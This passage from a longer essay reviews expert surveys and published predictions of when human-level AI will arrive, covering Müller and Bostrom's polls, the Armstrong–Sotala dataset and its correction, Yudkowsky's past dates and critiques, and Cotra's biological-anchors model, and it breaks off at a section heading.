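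For the opinion of leading AI researchers, 2050 is therefore the figure to use, though it comes from only 29 people. That page from AI Impacts wrongly lists the most-cited authors' medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the pooled figures. The same mistake appears in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and in Grace's notes on the book. The paper has 2024, 2050 and 2070, and so does the PT-AI website where Müller and Bostrom posted their results. Anyone relying on the incorrect row would conclude that the most-cited researchers and the AGI enthusiasts gave the same 50 per cent date, when the researchers' date was ten years later.

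### Late dates and "never"

The mean answer is much later than the median. For a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, the pooled median is 2040 and the mean is 2081. For a 90 per cent chance, they are 2075 and 2183. The questionnaire let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so no answer could be more than a few decades earlier than the median, but some were centuries later.

The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thought, though it doesn't show how late some of the dates were. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 3000, the median is 2040, but the mean is 2231, a date none of them had in mind. In a group of 170, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 moves the mean by 17 years and hardly affects the median.

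Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Two people ticked it for the 10 per cent date, seven for the 50 per cent date and 28 for the 90 per cent date. A respondent could tick "never" for the 90 per cent date without believing that HLMI is impossible. Someone who thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of ever arriving, for example, should give years for 10 and 50 per cent and tick "never" for 90.

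Leaving out seven people makes little difference to the 50 per cent median, but leaving out 28 makes the 90 per cent median too early. If the other 142 all gave a year, their median lies between the 71st and 72nd answers. Counting "never" as later than every year moves the median for the whole group to between the 85th and 86th. About 60 per cent of those who named a year, rather than half, would then fall before the median, so the 90 per cent date for the full group is probably some way after 2075.

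Another result suggests that some doubters did not tick "never". In the question on research approaches, 17.8 per cent of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" for the 50 per cent date. Most of the 30 must either have skipped that question or have named a date by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, despite having said that no method would contribute to it.

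### The people who did not answer

Some people declined to take the survey because they rejected its premise. Dreyfus wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. In their invitation to the most-cited authors, the organizers asked for replies "even (or especially)" from those who thought the exercise futile. But they also said that the answers would go into a book by Bostrom called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off the same people.

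To test for selection bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The one from the philosophy conference gave a 50 per cent date 55 years after that group's median but slightly before its mean. The two from the most-cited group gave dates averaging about 2025, 25 years before their group's median.

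Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people could hardly have provided any. The other 25 they pressed still refused, and anyone who considered the questionnaire misguided was more likely to be among them than among the three who answered. About 70 of the 100 most-cited authors never gave a date, and their opinions could move the median a long way in either direction.

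### Superintelligence and its consequences

Respondents also estimated how likely it was that, if HLMI existed, machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. This standard is lower than Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required superiority in practically every field. Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table combines the two good outcomes, and gives medians for superintelligence and means for outcomes.

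| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

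According to the abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, and the pooled median probability of 75 per cent supports this. But pooling matters more here than it did for the dates, because the most-cited authors thought this outcome no more likely than not, while the AGI group was almost certain of it. All four groups considered superintelligence within two years of HLMI unlikely.

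According to the abstract, respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The most-cited authors put it at about one in five, and they gave an existential catastrophe 8 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups, which is odd because they say elsewhere that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. The two more worried groups were also the two that had attended their conferences, and an interest in the risks of AI may have drawn some people there. Still, 8 per cent is a high probability for a catastrophe on that scale, and it comes from the researchers with the least connection to FHI.

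Both questions required people to assume that HLMI would exist. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, objected that this forced "non-believers" to answer, which would make their replies very hard to interpret. The question about outcomes also covered only the effects of HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom reported the replies under the heading of superintelligence and concluded that experts thought superintelligence was "quite possibly bad for humanity". Some respondents may have been thinking of unemployment caused by machines no better than an ordinary worker, a concern that several raised in their comments.

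### What Müller and Bostrom used the survey for

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They thought the results were reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence before it arrived. For readers who distrusted the survey, they offered the more modest argument that they knew of no compelling reason to expect progress in AI to stop, or to expect superintelligent machines to be good for people. This argument would be equally strong if every median were fifty years later.

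In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised Bostrom's use of such surveys and ran a rival one among fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni took this to refute Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Allan Dafoe, one of its research associates, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the two surveys and found their results similar.

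Both sides could claim support from the same data because Etzioni's categories were so broad. A respondent who expected HLMI in 2050 and superintelligence some time later would have had to choose "more than 25 years", as would one who expected superintelligence to take a thousand years. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell also argued that *Superintelligence* owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed.

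## MIRI's collection of published predictions, and the error in its first analysis

Around the time of FHI's polls, MIRI was collecting predictions that people had published unprompted. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the collection, and Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions made since 1950. They found 257, including arguments that AI is impossible, such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

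Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI used these 95 predictions to test whether experts forecast AI better than other people do. In 2012 they concluded that experts did not. More than three years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that Armstrong and Sotala had compared the wrong groups.

### Reducing a sentence to a year

Very few of the 95 predictions gave a probability, so Armstrong turned each one into a single year, his estimate of when its author expected human-level AI. He listed his rules in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012). He took the midpoint of a range, the date given a 50 per cent chance, and the median expert's answer in a survey. Some predictions were for AI below human level, such as a machine with a child's abilities, and others were for superintelligence. Armstrong used their dates unchanged, noting that the collection had about equal numbers of each.

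Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder, because they can describe a range or a deadline. In 1960, Herbert Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work "within twenty years". The midpoint rule gives 1970 if Simon meant any time up to 1980, but the date should be 1980 if he meant that the machines would take about twenty years. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided such cases one at a time. His decision mattered more for longer periods. For a forecast made in 2000 that AI would come "during this century", the two readings are fifty years apart.

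Armstrong also released a copy of the data without his estimates, so that others could make their own before seeing his. One entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as a non-expert prediction and no longer believed it.

### The findings of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* that gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common. They took this as strong evidence that experts were not forecasting well, since most people in a group that disagrees so widely must be wrong by decades.

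Armstrong and Sotala also tested the complaint that AI is always twenty years away. The usual explanation is that a forecaster who names such a date gets credit for working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can check. They labelled 62 predictions "expert", and 21 of these (34 per cent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39 per cent). The dates of 15 predictions had already passed, and a chart of these failures looked much like the charts for the two groups. They concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

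Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the comparison using a measure of spread. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. But similar spreads don't show that the two groups expect AI at the same time, because one group's dates could be thirty years later than the other's and vary just as much.

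### The Maes-Garreau law

A more personal explanation of the dates is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had given a talk in 1993 about people who publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. In a book that described the talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope among people who predicted other technologies.

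Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that in half of them the forecaster would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. He proposed the law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. This is much weaker than the pattern Maes reported, because a thirty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits Kelly's law but not that pattern.

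Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) placed AI within five years before or after the expected death. Sotala had earlier found six out of 37, counting one prediction per person and assuming that most people live to 80. Sotala had also checked the weaker version, in the discussion under Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012). Of 65 predictions, 31 placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 after it, so "most" is wrong there too, although Sotala did not restrict his count to favourable predictions, as Kelly's law does.

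AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test, using a revised version of the data. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, older people would expect it sooner, and the correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years to AI would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero. AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for predictions about copying minds, which might save the forecaster's life directly, whereas human-level AI would not. Maes's data is gone, so someone would have to collect those predictions again to test this.

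### Why experts might forecast AI badly

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists who study expertise have found that the nature of a task largely determines how well experts perform it. Experts do well on repetitive tasks that they can divide into parts and analyse objectively, and above all on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster can adjust after seeing the next day's weather, but someone who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 must wait up to 28 years for a single result.

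Predicting AI is also a unique task, and the experts disagree about what the machine would be like. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found clearly favourable to accurate prediction was that everyone expects and tolerates errors. They thought forecasters could do better by splitting the problem into parts, building explicit models and making shorter-term predictions that people can check. But surprisingly many forecasters had relied on their feelings alone. Armstrong later had volunteers score Kurzweil's shorter-term predictions.

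The paper also distinguishes "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people can complete with enough money and effort, and managers are often quite good at estimating how long it will take, at least for projects they are not part of. Insight requires new ideas, which nobody can schedule. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved in more than a century. In 2012 mathematicians could at least state exactly what they had to prove, whereas AI researchers did not know which ideas they were missing.

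Forecasts based on computing power, like those of Moravec and Kurzweil, treat AI as grind. Armstrong and Sotala accepted this approach only where the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and they thought the work on brain emulation was one of the few cases that did so convincingly. Their objection is a more general form of McCarthy's objection to Moravec, and it is a good one. Moravec and Kurzweil tried to answer it by arguing that the software would follow the hardware, but neither could show how long the necessary discoveries would take.

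The psychological argument is less decisive, because it doesn't show how large the errors will be. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that individual forecasts must often be wrong by decades, since they disagree by as much as a century, but that the collection may still be informative. The median forecast can be reasonable if people err in different directions. It is less reliable if they all make the same mistake, which is likely among people who read the same books.

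### The misread column

The error concerned the labels "expert" and "non-expert". Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noted that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last label seems to have covered both experts who gave their judgement without further reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' judgement. It applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of "experts" in the paper, which left 33 as "non-experts".

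Armstrong and Sotala had therefore grouped experts who gave no reasons with laypeople who deferred to experts, and compared them with a group made up of experts who gave reasons and most of the laypeople. An expert could move from one group to the other by adding an explanation. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both. Kurzweil's date hardly depended on whether he mentioned computing trends on a particular occasion, so the two groups unsurprisingly looked alike.

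These repeated names accounted for only a little over a tenth of the data, but other names were also misplaced. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the "non-experts". Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article containing Minsky's disputed prediction, was among the "experts".

Grace found about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, so the labels were still substantially related to expertise. But one of the groups had only 33 members, and mislabeling a few people could hide a real difference between the groups or create a false one. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for or against a difference.

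Both men agreed that they had made a mistake. In a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala explained that he had coded the data one way, and that a misunderstanding about what it meant had led to the false conclusion. He was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace had found the error because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

### What survived the correction

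The error invalidates the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, along with the two nearly equal spreads in the 2014 paper. Sotala argued that other evidence still supports the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive: they disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that this kind of expertise is hard to acquire. The error does not affect the finding about the Maes-Garreau law, which did not use the labels.

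AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups by their apparent field of work. Armstrong then used these groups to make a new comparison, which Grace published with the correction.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
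| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions differed widely by occupation. AGI researchers and futurists were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and people outside these fields rarely did. However, the groups are small. The 54 per cent for AGI researchers is seven predictions out of 13, and the 13 per cent for "others" is probably one out of eight.

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still showed a clear tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away. For AI researchers outside AGI, this tendency is mild. About a quarter of their predictions fell in that fifteen-year period and about half were spread over the other sixty years within the 75-year limit, so the period had only about twice as many predictions per year as the rest. The 2012 analysis also found 36 per cent of the predictions in a ten-year period, while the corrected analysis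 found the same share spread over fifteen years.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Predictions could cluster around twenty years ahead because forecasters want to sound relevant without the risk of being proved wrong, but an honest forecaster could also give the same answer for decades. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year should give it an even chance of arriving within twenty years. If ten years pass without AI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the date with even odds is again twenty years away. Forecasts that keep moving back may therefore reflect a lack of new information rather than a bias. AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates around twenty years ahead, and little evidence that a bias was the cause.

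Armstrong and Sotala had supported the complaint by observing that the 15 failed predictions looked like all the others. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this is misleading. Short-range predictions fail sooner than long-range ones, so they are overrepresented among the failures at any given time.

An example similar to one from AI Impacts shows the effect. Suppose that thirty people made predictions in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, ten people said that AI would take ten years, ten said twenty and ten said thirty. By the end of 2010, all 30 of the ten-year predictions had failed, but only 20 of the twenty-year predictions and 10 of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures were therefore ten-year predictions, although these made up only a third of all the predictions and forecasting habits had not changed.

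If the failures in the real data do resemble the whole collection, later forecasters must have made fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones. The resemblance would then suggest that forecasting habits had changed, whereas Armstrong and Sotala inferred that they had not. Fifteen failures are too few to establish either conclusion. The fact that all 15 were too early is not very informative either, because in 2012 a prediction could fail only by being too early.

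A direct comparison of older and newer predictions is more useful. AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 expected AI after similar intervals. The share who expected it within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the overall median of 30 years. If half of such predictions normally fell below that median, all six would do so by chance only once in 64 times. But Donald Michie's much larger survey of 1972 had a median of 50 years, so those six people may not have been typical even of their own time.

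### AI Impacts' cleaned version

The original 95 entries included duplicates, the results of whole surveys and predictions that were not about general AI. According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed these, along with entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. Where a person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, it kept only one. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, for a total of 65. The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030, but the mean rose from 2040 to 2046 because a few very late dates affect it strongly.

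AI Impacts also replaced the single year for each statement with up to two years. The "likely year" is the first in which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the median of these is 2037. The "unlikely year" is the last in which the statement implies that AI is still unlikely to exist, and the median of these is 2033. A prediction of AI "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. A statement that AI will not exist by 2080 gives only an unlikely year, 2080, and Simon's "within twenty years" would give only a likely year, 1980.

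The new method avoids an odd result of Armstrong's midpoint rule, which could place the estimates "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people who use either phrase probably mean much the same. But the new method can set the date too late. If someone says AI will obviously exist before 3000, the method records 3000 as the likely year, although the speaker may expect AI within decades. The median of 2037 is therefore more like a latest date than a best estimate of what forecasters believed.

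It also combines predictions from more than half a century. The median likely year is 2042 for predictions made since 2000, about 17 years later than for earlier ones.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The median likely year for predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Grace (2015) reported in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85 per cent of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The median was about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though each of these groups had only six members. A colleague of Grace's had sorted the forecasters into these groups quickly, mostly from personal knowledge of the field, and probably already knew some of their predictions.

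This gap has the same three possible explanations as the one in FHI's polls, and Grace tried to tell them apart by the pattern of predicted dates. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, all their waiting times might be shorter by the same proportion. If optimists choose the field, AGI researchers' dates should resemble the earlier of the dates given by other AI researchers. If AGI researchers know more, their dates might lie closer together. She found that all three explanations would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data.

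AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* adds that the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. Halving every waiting time would produce this pattern, because it would shorten a ten-year wait by five years and a 120-year wait by sixty. The other two explanations might also produce it.

Grace thought that selection must explain at least part of the difference, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, which would be about two decades for AGI researchers. Correcting for this bias matters because AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, so including more or fewer of their predictions could move the median by years.

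### Public statements and surveys

MIRI acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction, which probably skewed its collection. AI Impacts estimated the effect by comparing survey results with the public statements of similar people. For example, the median likely year for human-level AI was 2033 in statements by AGI researchers and 2040 in the survey at the AGI-09 conference.

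In four of the seven comparisons, AI Impacts could calculate a single difference. The survey dates were 23, 11 and 7 years later than those in the statements in three cases and 2 years earlier in the fourth, which averages to just under ten years later. In the other three, the respondents came from more than one group, and the survey median fell within the range for those groups.

AI Impacts called the comparison rough and concluded that self-selection probably makes the dates predicted in public statements less than a decade too early. Two of the four differences come from Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI and AGI researchers, which also supplied some of the statements used for comparison. That overlap could make the difference look smaller than it is.

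The median date for one of the three remaining surveys should also be later. AI Impacts recorded a median of 2056 for the survey at the AI@50 conference, fifty years after the conference took place. But most respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never", so 2056 is only the earliest the median could be.

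## MIRI's own dates and its case against naming one

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several dates for the Singularity before and just after he co-founded the institute that became MIRI, but later argued that nobody can predict such dates reliably. He wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* at seventeen, on 18 November 1996 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a passage quoted on Laurel Papworth's blog, he compared the trend in computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and found that "the numbers match in: 2021".

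The essay then supposes that AIs take over the research on faster computers. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work, and the AIs run on the improved computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. A reader who applied this series to the computers of 2001 found that their speed would become infinite in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could begin only once AIs equal to human researchers existed.

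### From 2020 to 2008

In 1999 Yudkowsky distinguished the date he expected from the date he wanted. In a mailing-list message that September, *Re: Singularity?*, he wrote that AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. He also wrote that year: "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020; nanowar, before 2015." A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Nanowar is war fought with molecular machines, and he feared such a war would destroy humanity first.

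*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and added that "this is not the most likely date". Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he thought it was the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived. His earlier *The next 100 months* (1999), a "hoped-for timeline", put the Singularity on 8 January 2008. That day, a Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist when he wrote, would borrow the world's spare computing power. The seed AI would begin rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and the Singularity would follow at two in the afternoon.

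By January 2001, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity at about the time he had hoped for. A correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that his range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.

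He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that his earlier figure had been 10¹⁷ operations per second, available in 2025. The new figure was therefore about 10¹³ or 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's two estimates. This reduction removes 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at eighteen months each, which would by itself move the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

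When another reader asked for the design, Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to build the machine, and hadn't claimed to have written the design down. Nobody else could therefore check his most important reason for the new date. A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a range of "2005-2020, with the more likely range being 2008-2015", but didn't say how probable either range was.

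Yudkowsky later asked visitors to his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalled spray-painting "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He still thought six years of hard work might have been enough, for all anyone knew in 1999, but he thought the correct forecast would have been "I don't know". He also objected to anyone using his mistake as evidence that nobody else could do better.

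### The Uncertain Future

In about 2009 the Singularity Institute released The Uncertain Future, a web tool meant to replace single dates with probabilities. Visitors entered probability distributions for several quantities that affect the date, such as how long computers would keep improving, how much computing power a humanlike AI would need, and how likely a catastrophe was to interrupt research. The program combined their answers into a curve showing the chance of AI by each year. In a conference paper, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, the tool's makers said they wanted forecasters to stop telling stories about one future and assign probabilities to many.

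As a simplified example, suppose a visitor thinks AI requires computers to become a thousand, a million or a billion times more powerful, and considers each equally likely. That takes about 10, 20 or 30 doublings. The visitor also thinks each doubling is as likely to take one year as two. The six combinations give waits of 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60 years. A forecaster who used only the middle values, 20 doublings at eighteen months each, would predict AI in 30 years. The full calculation gives an even chance of AI within 20 years and a one-in-six chance of a 60-year wait.

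If AI needs a discovery that a visitor leaves out of the inputs, the tool's curve will be wrong however carefully the visitor fills in the rest. Muehlhauser later called the tool a "toy model".

### Thirty years and a hundred years

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the institute preferred to limit forecasters' confidence rather than name a date. In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, they thought it a mistake to be 90 per cent confident that AI would arrive by 2100, or 90 per cent confident that it would not. They cited the field's record of failed predictions as a reason to doubt that it would arrive by then, and the prospect of brain emulation and several developments that could speed up research as reasons to think it might.

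Muehlhauser set narrower limits the following year in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI in one to ten decades and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable. Muehlhauser considered it unreasonable to be 70 per cent confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away.

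These limits exclude Aaronson's estimate if he held it with much confidence, but they exclude little else. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive within thirty years, and gives it a 65 per cent chance by 2043, satisfies both limits. So does someone who thinks it will probably take more than a century, and gives it only a 35 per cent chance by 2113.

Muehlhauser set such wide limits mainly because software progress is irregular. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one planning problem he cited. Better processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Other areas, such as getting computers to understand language, had improved very slowly.

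Like Armstrong and Sotala, Muehlhauser compared the missing ideas in AI to unsolved problems in mathematics, where experts have misjudged even the order in which problems would be solved. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would live to see a proof about a certain power of two. The proof about the power of two came within a few years and Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open when he wrote in 2013.

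A social collapse or a decision not to build human-level AI would delay it, while a breakthrough in neuroscience or a race between governments could bring it forward. Muehlhauser did not know which of these would happen, or in what order.

He nevertheless thought forecasters could improve by giving numerical probabilities, averaging many people's estimates and naming events that would show which future was approaching. He found evidence for and against this in computer chess. At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One chose the correct year, 1997, and 29 chose a later year or "never", although extending the trend in computer chess gave almost the right answer. But the trend did not show what else computers would be able to do by then. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines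 very close to ultraintelligence, and it did not.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect a clear warning before human-level AI arrives. The essay starts from a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event to do the same for human-level AI, and thought many experts would still call it distant when it was close.

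Yudkowsky's historical examples were people at the forefront of their fields. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi doubted that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible, then produced one three years later. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

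These cases show that a technology can be two or three years away without its inventors knowing. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Yudkowsky did not count the technologies that experts correctly called distant. He said he was not arguing that AI was near.

### Why equal power does not date equal ability

Yudkowsky criticizes brain-based forecasts most fully in a 2021 dialogue, where he debates imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. The imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, which is a misreading of *Mind Children*.

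In the dialogue, the arrival of AI depends on three quantities. The first is the available computing power, which rises fairly steadily and which forecasters can plot. The second is knowledge of how to build minds, which also grows, but nobody knows how to measure it. The third is how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought people knew "almost nothing" about this. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AI becomes possible when the available computing power meets it. This supports a forecast that AI will come eventually, but it gives no date, because forecasters can't plot how the requirement falls.

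Yudkowsky rejected using the brain as a point on the missing line, even though it is a working intelligence whose computing power people can estimate. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so the brain's operations per second are no better a guide to when AI will arrive than its wattage.

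Brains and chips differ in speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking the steps in turn, but the reverse is often impossible. Some tasks that occupy many neurons might therefore need far fewer operations on a chip. In 2001 Yudkowsky used this argument to lower an estimate of the brain's computing power and bring his date forward. In 2021 he used it to reject such estimates entirely. The later use is sounder, because the argument gives a reason to think a machine could need less computing than a brain, but no way to estimate how much less or when anyone will know how to build it.

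The comparison with energy is weaker. Extra computation lets a program search further or learn from more examples, while extra electricity helps only if it powers more computation. Computing power could therefore be a useful guide to ability even though electrical power is not. Its usefulness depends on how much AI has improved with more computing, which we can't determine from Yudkowsky's analogy.

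### Ajeya Cotra's model

The dialogue's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Where Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train one. Her model calculates this total from the size of a neural network comparable to the brain and the number of examples needed to train it. It then projects when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms. She also considered other biological comparisons, including the computation in a human childhood and in all of evolution, and combined the results into one distribution.

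The report gives a 10 per cent chance by 2031 of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gives a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. This forecast is much more complete than Moravec's or Kurzweil's.

Yudkowsky thought the added detail made the report more persuasive without making it more accurate. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he wrote. He also pointed out that the report's median forecast was about thirty years away, which fits a rule of thumb, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that such forecasts are always thirty years out. Like the complaint that AI is always twenty years away, this is a reason to be suspicious of the forecast but doesn't refute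 it.

His more specific objection was to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that researchers replace methods as well as making them more efficient. On his reading, her assumption implied that the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at Go in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers. He expected the first human-level AI to use computation in some way that Cotra's inputs did not describe.

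The imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model can still provide a rough latest date, because a better method would only move the forecast earlier. Yudkowsky answers that Cotra's approach might not work at all, in which case it sets no limit. But he had also called her estimate predictably too late, and he admits that the two criticisms are hard to reconcile. He then distinguishes between them, saying that the biological calculation is very weak evidence about the date and that, on his own view of AI, her dates "happen to be too long".

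### The defence of computing power

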